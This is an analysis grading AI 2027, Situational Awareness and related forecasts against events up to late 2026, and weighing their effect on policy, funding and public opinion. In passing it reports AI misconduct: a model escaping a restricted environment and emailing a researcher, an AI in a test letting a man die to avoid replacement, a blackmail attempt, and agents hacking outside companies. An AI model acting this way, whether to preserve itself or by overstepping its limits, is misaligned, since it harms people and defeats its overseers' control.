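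Bets are another way to make readers think about odds. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on the rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 students, 63% preferred the sequence red-green-red-red-red-green to the same sequence without its last roll, although the longer one can never win unless the shorter one does. When a different group chose between two arguments about a similar pair of sequences, 76% picked the correct one, that the shorter sequence wins whenever the longer one does. Readers of a scenario can reason the same way by asking which events would make them lose a bet on its main claim and which would not affect it.

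The date needs the most care because it reaches people who read nothing else. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's essay, a hardware engineer told Kokotajlo that he had in effect told everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, since the team's medians had been later than 2027. The engineer replied that many others also thought the team was confident about 2027, which was what it had become known for, and suggested showing on the front page how the forecast was changing. Many more people would have seen a median beside the title than one in a footnote.

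## How have the predictions fared so far?

Kokotajlo's team publishes each change in its forecast on a blog, not beside the title of *AI 2027*. Since February 2026 it has also graded the scenario against events, and outsiders have graded both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. Most of the dates that made these documents famous fall in 2027 or later, so the grades cover only predictions about the period before then.

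### Turning a story into a score

*AI 2027* mostly gives dates without odds, so its authors grade it by comparing the actual pace of events with the scenario's. For each measurable prediction, they estimate a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long as in the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation shows how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. Two months of story took six months of real time, which is a multiplier of about 0.33. Lifland has given the team's own figure as 0.44. The period is so short that starting the count about five weeks earlier would account for the difference.

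Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress overall was running at 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months become 32, so the advance would start around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

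The table lists some of the items behind that figure. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing faults in real software, and the best score at publication was about 72%. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income, scaled up to a year.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
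| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon, against a typical run of the forecasting model | pace of 1 | pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve on the team's graph | pace of 1 | pace of 0.66 |

Time horizons have two scores because the team's graph showed a steeper curve than its model produced. Averaging by category puts the overall pace at 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the category average was the better guide.

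In July a note on the same post raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because the August review dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of the clear misses. Dropping them is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it makes the August figure hard to compare with February's.

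The February grading gave a pace of only 17% for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research on better algorithms. Steve Newman, who had used Amdahl's law to criticise the scenario in 2025, argued in his newsletter Second Thoughts that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

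Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the team thought in April 2025 that AI already made research 1.2 times as fast, and predicted 1.5 times by early 2026. Suppose it now thinks the true figures were 1.0 and 1.25. The speed-up grew by 0.25, close to the predicted 0.30, but measured from the old starting point of 1.2 it grew by only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction. Newman corrected the post. The low score was still a real miss, because the team had been wrong about how useful AI was in the month it published.

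### What outsiders found

Readers started checking AI 2027's predictions within months. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) questioned an early tracker's claim of "100% accuracy" for the scenario. By then, only about 13% of the wait for the scenario's self-improving AI was over. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had placed in August had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the delay a matter of "weeks, not months". But if the first five months of the story took six months, events were moving at 0.83 times the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive that summer.

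A volunteer in Hamburg who helps companies adopt AI has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. In the spring of 2026 the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The 27 that were at least on track make up 51% of the list, or 61% of the 44 that could be tested, though the "emerging" label leaves a lot of room for judgment. The tracker's more interesting finding is that dangers were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Test scores lagged, while hacking ability and quarrels between the government and AI companies came early.

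FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) noted the same thing. Its assessment carries more weight because the company's forecasters had helped with the original timelines work, expected slower progress than the authors did, and found the story far-fetched. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, struck them most. It found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. It gained this ability as a by-product of getting better at code, as Agent-1 does in the scenario. When researchers told Mythos to try to break out of a restricted environment, it did, and emailed one of them. Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations.

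FutureSearch admits that it is hard to grade a story for accuracy, and its own comparison shows why. In the scenario, officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused some military uses of its models, until a judge blocked the order. FutureSearch counts this as a parallel. The politics are similar, but a reader who looks for resemblances after the event will find some. The forecasters moved their date for the superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

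### The entries for 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after that, since the earlier part mostly extended existing trends. The record for 2026 is nearly complete. The table draws on the August review, FutureSearch, and Todd's comparison of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

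| In the scenario | On the record |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster at the leading company | The authors judged this chapter "very on-point" |
| Mid-2026: the leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Not achieved, in the authors' judgement |
| Mid-2026: China starts merging its AI research under one company | No sign of it by August |
| Mid-2026: China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months, by one combined index |
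| September 2026: annualised revenue of $38 billion at the leading company | About $65 billion at Anthropic |
| Late 2026: the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with the leading company | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and fell out with the Pentagon in February 2026 |
| January 2027: the company keeps a model that might escape in-house | Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, though its abilities fell short of the story's |

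The scenario's largest error is about China. The theft of Agent-2, the arms race and both endings depend on the Chinese government having put one company in charge of the country's AI, and on China being close behind the United States. The authors say they are not China experts, but thought they would have heard of such a merger. FutureSearch took China's absence as a reason to expect it to play a smaller role.

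Progress on long tasks has been at least as fast as the forecast. At Lifland and Jurkovic's starting pace, the 80% time horizon would have reached just under two hours by April 2026, or about two hours and 20 minutes on their accelerating curve. By Todd's account, the best models had reached three hours by then. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons at 50% success were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, but on a new and harder set of tasks, so the figure is not directly comparable with the old curve.

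Those tasks have answers that a computer or a person can check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI 2027* described its early-2026 model as brilliant at well-specified coding problems and bad at even simple long tasks. In late 2026, models struggle more with vague work than with long work. This is closer to the gap that FutureSearch estimated at 18 months of progress in the original forecast.

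The scenario gives no figure for how much code AI writes, but the companies do. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but METR thinks the company's overall progress in AI has only about doubled in speed. If both figures are roughly right, writing code was not the main limit on research speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks of two to four hours that staff gave them in October. That is double the 23% they completed in March, but they still failed more than half of the tasks.

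### The authors' own dates

The authors' forecasts have shifted more than the course of events has. The table shows the year or month by which each author thought the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

| When they forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | about mid-2030 |
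| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably during 2027 | probably during 2027 |

The columns track different milestones, so they do not quite form a single series. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. Lifland calls the superhuman coder "somewhat stronger". In 2025, the dates moved later because the team built a better model and progress was slightly slower than expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why they moved earlier again in early 2026. According to FutureSearch, METR's time horizons were doubling every four months instead of the 5.5 the team had assumed, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for the milestone.

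By August the team no longer wanted to depend on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made them twice as fast as they would be unaided, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. In this method the extra speed doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own improvement, and it gives an earlier date.

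The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, while a METR study had measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The three authors also disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% range for when the automated coder would arrive ended in April 2030, and Lifland's ended in October 2070.

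In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. They were responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, which is the figure the update uses. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

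All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They estimate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. A cruder calculation gives a smaller lead. *AI 2027* attributes half of all progress to algorithms, so overall progress is 1.7 times as fast when algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast, and the scenario reaches that level around January 2027. The measure that scored worst in February is now ahead by either calculation.

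There are good reasons not to accept all of the team's conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but grew uneasy, and objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superb at everything. An AI may need data from other fields that it cannot get by thinking faster. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

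In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, reaches a more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and that simple extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. The team's own model was wrong about the present only three months after they updated it, which is a reason to be cautious about its next set of dates too.

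### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner has not published a running grade of his essay, so others have graded it. In mid-2026, two years after it came out, a volunteer who runs an online scorecard graded eight of its main claims.

| Claim in *Situational Awareness* | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
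| Investment accelerates towards the trillion-dollar scale | On track, and ahead |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead | Wrong |
| Models can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion follows between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage | Too early |

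The grade for effective compute rests on an audit that Nathan Delisle made in June 2025, a year after publication. Delisle checked each component of the sum separately and found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models landing up to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) above or below the trend line. That margin is wide enough that a prediction of a hundredfold gain over two years would pass if the actual gain were anywhere from about 30-fold to 300-fold.

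Another evaluation, from March 2026, covered more of the essay's claims and found that revenue was the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had sketched a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, but the most generous count in March was about $60 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so the prediction was off by months if their revenues are counted jointly. The same evaluation found that models had met the benchmarks Aschenbrenner named, but without the shocking leap he described.

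Aschenbrenner's claim about open models failed more plainly. He expected the best methods to stay secret inside American companies, leaving freely downloadable models further behind. But in mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best closed models, at a fraction of the price. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

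Some of this progress came from real inventions, and some may have come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Progress through distillation still counts against the prediction, because it means secrets leaked through a product's answers. The very best models are still closed, as Aschenbrenner's defenders can point out, but his case for treating algorithms and weights as state secrets needed the broader claim. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, better security protects a lead of only a few months. Those months could decide a great deal in an intelligence explosion, so the failed prediction weakens his argument but doesn't refute it.

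The government project is still possible within its deadline, but Washington has moved in other directions. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove safeguards from its models. The government makes a similar threat under the same law in *AI 2027*. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the terms of a contract, which is far short of moving scientists into secure government facilities. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic also sold shares to the public, which would be an odd step for a company preparing for nationalisation.

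### Could powerful AI have come in 2026?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. By December 2026, powerful AI as he defined it had not publicly arrived, but models met part of the definition. They had solved famous mathematics problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, and they could work alone for hours. The definition also covers most other fields and everything a person can do through a computer, and there the tests that METR's staff threw away and OpenAI's 46% are both evidence that models fell short.

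This does not make him wrong, because "could come as early as" gives only the earliest date he thought possible, and a later arrival would not contradict it. Anthropic has since said more firmly that it expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define that prediction precisely enough to test. It judged the prediction unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making one.

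### Most other forecasters were slower

Whether *AI 2027* did well depends partly on what other people expected. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would perform in 2025. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
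| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group was more bullish than almost anyone, yet it underestimated revenue by about half. It also overestimated how much the public would worry, as did *AI 2027*. In its August review, the *AI 2027* team calls its forecast of public attention its biggest mistake, though it wonders whether it chose the wrong survey question.

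Todd's comparison covers a longer period and finds that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

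Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in one scenario, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts compared with the others. That scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecasts at publication, so they expected some slippage. The sceptics did better on the economy. Todd agreed with most forecasters that large effects on output and employment would not appear by now, and they have not.

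### Marking one's own work

Nearly everyone grading these predictions has a stake in the results. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario and uses the result as evidence for its next forecast. Epoch AI wrote its survey analysis with the AI Futures Project. Todd was scoring his own forecasts, and he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which made the film about *AI 2027*. The volunteer who graded Aschenbrenner's essay runs the scorecard site and disclosed that Claude, an AI model, had gathered much of the evidence.

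For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review that also publicly grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts since 2018. The 48% hit rate suggests that the grading is not lenient, but the authors also chose which questions to ask.

There is little sign that the *AI 2027* team inflated its scores. It preferred the lower of two averages, graded itself harshly on uplift, and published the spreadsheet so that anyone can redo the calculations. FutureSearch, which had reason to find fault, came to agree with much of the scenario. Critics worry more about which predictions were graded. Revenue, test scores and computing power are easy to look up, but they are also the easiest to predict from trends. A commenter on Newman's newsletter complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which things carry on as usual until early 2027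 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and that being right about the first does not imply being right about the second.

Newman had written that his own view and the explosive one make nearly the same predictions for the period before very strong AI arrives. Lifland expected useful evidence before then but feared that people would miss it, because none of it might be obviously conclusive. METR's report on Anthropic is the closest thing to such evidence so far, but readers outside the company can see less than half of what persuaded METR.

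## Did they change the debate or policy?

The documents' influence is a separate question from their accuracy. The evidence that a document affected policy is strong when someone who made the decision names it, the timing fits, and no other cause explains the change as well. Naming matters because politicians were already talking about a race with China before Aschenbrenner wrote, so a speech about that race doesn't show that the speaker had read him. Other causes are hardest to rule out in 2026, when essays, new models and security incidents appeared within days of one another.

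This test will miss some real effects, because officials rarely give sources for their speeches and a congressional aide can borrow from an essay without telling anyone. Even when a politician names a document, it may not have influenced them, since politicians like to quote people who already agree with them.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and some people in the effective altruism movement soon blamed him for the recommendation because many important people had read his essay. The 793-page report mentions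 AGI only a handful of times, all in passages recommending the programme, so there is little in it to show where the proposal came from.

The best evidence on that is an interview in Axios (2025) with Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, who said he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. He argued that the United States had to get there first, and that it should expect China's progress to surprise it at any time and not rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. He did not name any essay in the published excerpt. His plan also differs from Aschenbrenner's. Kuiken had in mind government contracts with AI companies, as in the Apollo programme, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the state to move the final stage of the work into secure facilities.

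*Situational Awareness* may have made this recommendation easier to propose, but a commission that exists to study competition with China could easily have reached it without the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, describes the idea as common in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" brought it into the mainstream. The same passage cites the commission's recommendation but does not claim that the essay led to it. The timing fits, but no commissioner is known to have named the essay, and the commission's focus on China explains the recommendation at least as well.

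Congress has not set up the programme. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which put the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on AI-assisted science and left the AI companies in private hands. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says the order explicitly invoked the Manhattan Project.

Policy on chip exports moved away from what Aschenbrenner wanted. The Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting exports of AI chips in May 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more powerful chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" In November 2025 the government approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

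### Lawmakers on losing control of AI

A House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025, 12 weeks after *AI 2027* came out and five weeks after Vice President Vance said he had read it. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the committee's members showed an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

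Some of their questions resembled parts of the scenario. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI might create an independent actor the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research. Ritchie Torres wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument.

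The official transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) does not mention *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness*. Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and displayed a reported remark from OpenAI about building a bunker before releasing AGI. He also raised an Anthropic experiment, published the week before, in which an AI let a man die to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn asked about an earlier test in which Claude attempted blackmail. New lab results and films explain these questions at least as well as *AI 2027* does.

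Wording from one essay does appear in the transcript. Jack Clark, Amodei's colleague at Anthropic, testified that "a country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase from *Machines of Loving Grace*, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another witness, then used the phrase and credited Clark. Clark would probably have given much the same dates if Amodei had never written the essay.

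That same week, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and a group funded by Meta was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements supporting it. Lawmakers could be alarmed by AI and still consider regulating it less.

The clearest case of a legislator quoting one of these essays comes from the UK House of Lords. On 29 January 2026, three days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. He said that Amodei's call that week had struck him, and quoted the line that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to the transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

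Amodei's essay did not prompt the campaign, however. Hunt thanked ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. He also cited a report from the UK's AI Security Institute and Hassabis's remark in Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries did. Peers had already held a similar debate on 8 January. In that debate Lord Fairfax, whom ControlAI had also helped, relied on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, and on the 2023 statement about extinction risk signed by AI scientists and company heads (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hunt was also using Amodei's words to argue for a measure that Amodei rejects. Among other peers, Baroness Neville-Jones did not expect a moratorium in the short term, and Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable.

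ControlAI could have passed on the scenario's ideas without naming it. The group interviewed Lifland about *AI 2027* in the spring of 2025. It also wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. But ControlAI exists to oppose superintelligence, so it did not need the scenario to decide what to ask for. Such bills, which individual MPs introduce without the government's backing, also rarely become law.

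Other campaigners did similar work. According to Westminster Brief's record of a House of Commons debate on AI safety, the MP who opened it thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI and a campaigner who wrote the book *Driven to Extinction*. Speakers in both the Commons and the Lords acknowledged help from groups that campaign about the dangers of AI. Vance's remark is still the only known case of a senior official saying he had read *AI 2027*, and Vance did not connect it to any decision.

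### Grants, investments and careers

The evidence of an effect on funding is better. In September 2025 the AI Futures Project announced a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, and $3.05 million from private donors, for a total of $4.49 million. The team had said it needed between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to keep working through 2026 and hire up to five people, so this closed most of its funding gap. The fund also offered to match the next $500,000 in donations.

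Supporters who commented on the appeal praised *AI 2027*. One said that being able to share it made it easier to talk concretely with family and colleagues about what might be coming. Neel Nanda, who gave a token donation, was very impressed by the scenario but called his gift a bet on the team and its future judgment. Austin Chen also emphasised the team's accomplishments and expected larger funders to support it amply. The announcement does not give the large donors' reasons. The scenario very probably helped, since it was the project's main published work and the money came within six months, but nobody knows how much the team would have raised without it.

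At least one investor in Aschenbrenner's fund, Graham Duncan, has said he found *Situational Awareness* provocative, which meets the first condition of the test. The essay also made Aschenbrenner known to strangers. He had written for people interested in AI safety before, but Fortune (2025) writes that for most people he appeared "seemingly overnight" in June 2024. Some of the fund's first backers already knew him, so the essay does not account for all of the money. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, including investment gains, which was over 300 times what the AI Futures Project had raised.

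The evidence on careers is much thinner. Two players said the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise had changed their career paths, but they were less than 1% of participants, and the team reported no survey of the rest. They also credited a four-hour game rather than reading the scenario. 80,000 Hours has no good data on the later choices of people who watched its film either.

### The events of 2026

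The timing condition becomes harder to apply in 2026 because so much happened at once.

| Date in 2026 | Essays, letters and posts | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated slowdown | |
| 9 July | *AI 2040* recommends a verified slowdown | |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked outside companies |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases Astra; Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence |
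| 6 to 12 September | Pachocki, Coxon and Amodei publish their warnings | |
| 29 September | | Companies and President Trump sign the White House Accord |
| 3 November | | Congressional elections |

One version of the July letter's website listed 1,171 signatories, and the next day Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a higher number. The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Some coverage presented this request for the means to slow down as a call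 to slow down now, as in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

*AI 2040* had made a related proposal 19 days earlier, and its plan needs the kind of tools that the employees later requested. But Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown five weeks before *AI 2040* came out (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On the letter's website, signatories also pointed to their own experience. Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for ten years, wrote that its speed had been a surprise every few months in recent years. *AI 2040* may have influenced some signatories, but the letter would make sense without it.

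The hacking incident is a stronger rival cause. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman calls the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and says the industry may have to pace AI development so that society has time to adapt. The incident probably explains much of the attention the letter got, but it may not explain why people drafted it, since a week is a short time to write a letter and collect more than 1,100 signatures from rival companies.

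Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, set prison terms of up to 20 years, and pause advanced AI until regulations are in place, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Common Dreams reported that after Coxon's thread, Sanders said he would soon introduce the legislation because the people building AI admitted it could threaten humanity's future. But he had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted, so the thread gave him an argument for a bill he had already decided on.

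Sanders seems to have formed his view through conversations over more than a year. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection of politicians' statements from If Anyone Builds It, quotes his remark in the summer of 2025 that "very, very knowledgeable people" feared losing control of AI. He had spoken that day to one of them, whom he did not name. Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’* that he called for urgent action after meeting technology leaders in California. He then held a panel on Capitol Hill, where a researcher estimated that superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to Responsible Statecraft. Any of the essays might have reached him through these people, but he is not known to have named one as a reason for the bill.

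On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei had called for outside evaluators 17 days before the signing, and the heads of several rival companies had backed him. This is the strongest case that an essay influenced the White House, but the only evidence is the timing and a partial resemblance. Amodei also wanted limits on the speed of development, and Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed fears about AI as the product of a campaign. The hacking incident gave the government its own reason to act, and companies facing proposals like Sanders's had reason to prefer a voluntary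 agreement to a law.

An executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Under that usage, the term covers even simple tools such as spam filters. The essays may have helped to make the term familiar, but the government did not adopt the meaning it has in them.

The essays had no visible effect on the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reported that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Shumer and Citrini had written about job losses, but voters could also see for themselves that the market for office jobs was weak. The main documents have little to do with electricity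 bills or children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Public opinion

*AI 2027* predicts that 4% of Americans will name AI in 2027 when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem, and polls will be able to test this. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected so few because they thought AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and answers to this question were hard to shift. Only 1% of Americans had named climate change the month before the scenario was published. At the end of 2025, about eight months after publication, about 0.6% named computers or technology.

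That low figure is weak evidence of how many readers the scenario persuaded. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so even if all of the website's million or so early visitors had been American adults who then named AI as the top problem, the national figure would have risen by less than 0.4 percentage points. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so 0.6% is about six of them, and chance alone can move a result that small by about half a point. Comparing this poll before and after publication therefore couldn't detect the scenario's effect on its own readers. It could detect a much wider change in opinion, spread by news coverage and conversation, but new models and job losses could also explain such a change.

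The videos could in principle have had a larger effect. If the 80,000 Hours film's 10 million views had all come from different American adults, they would equal about 3.7% of the adult population. But some viewers live elsewhere or watched more than once, and the average viewer saw less than a third of the film. If one in 20 of those 10 million had come to see AI as the country's most important problem, the share of adults with that view would have risen by about 0.2 points, again too small to notice.

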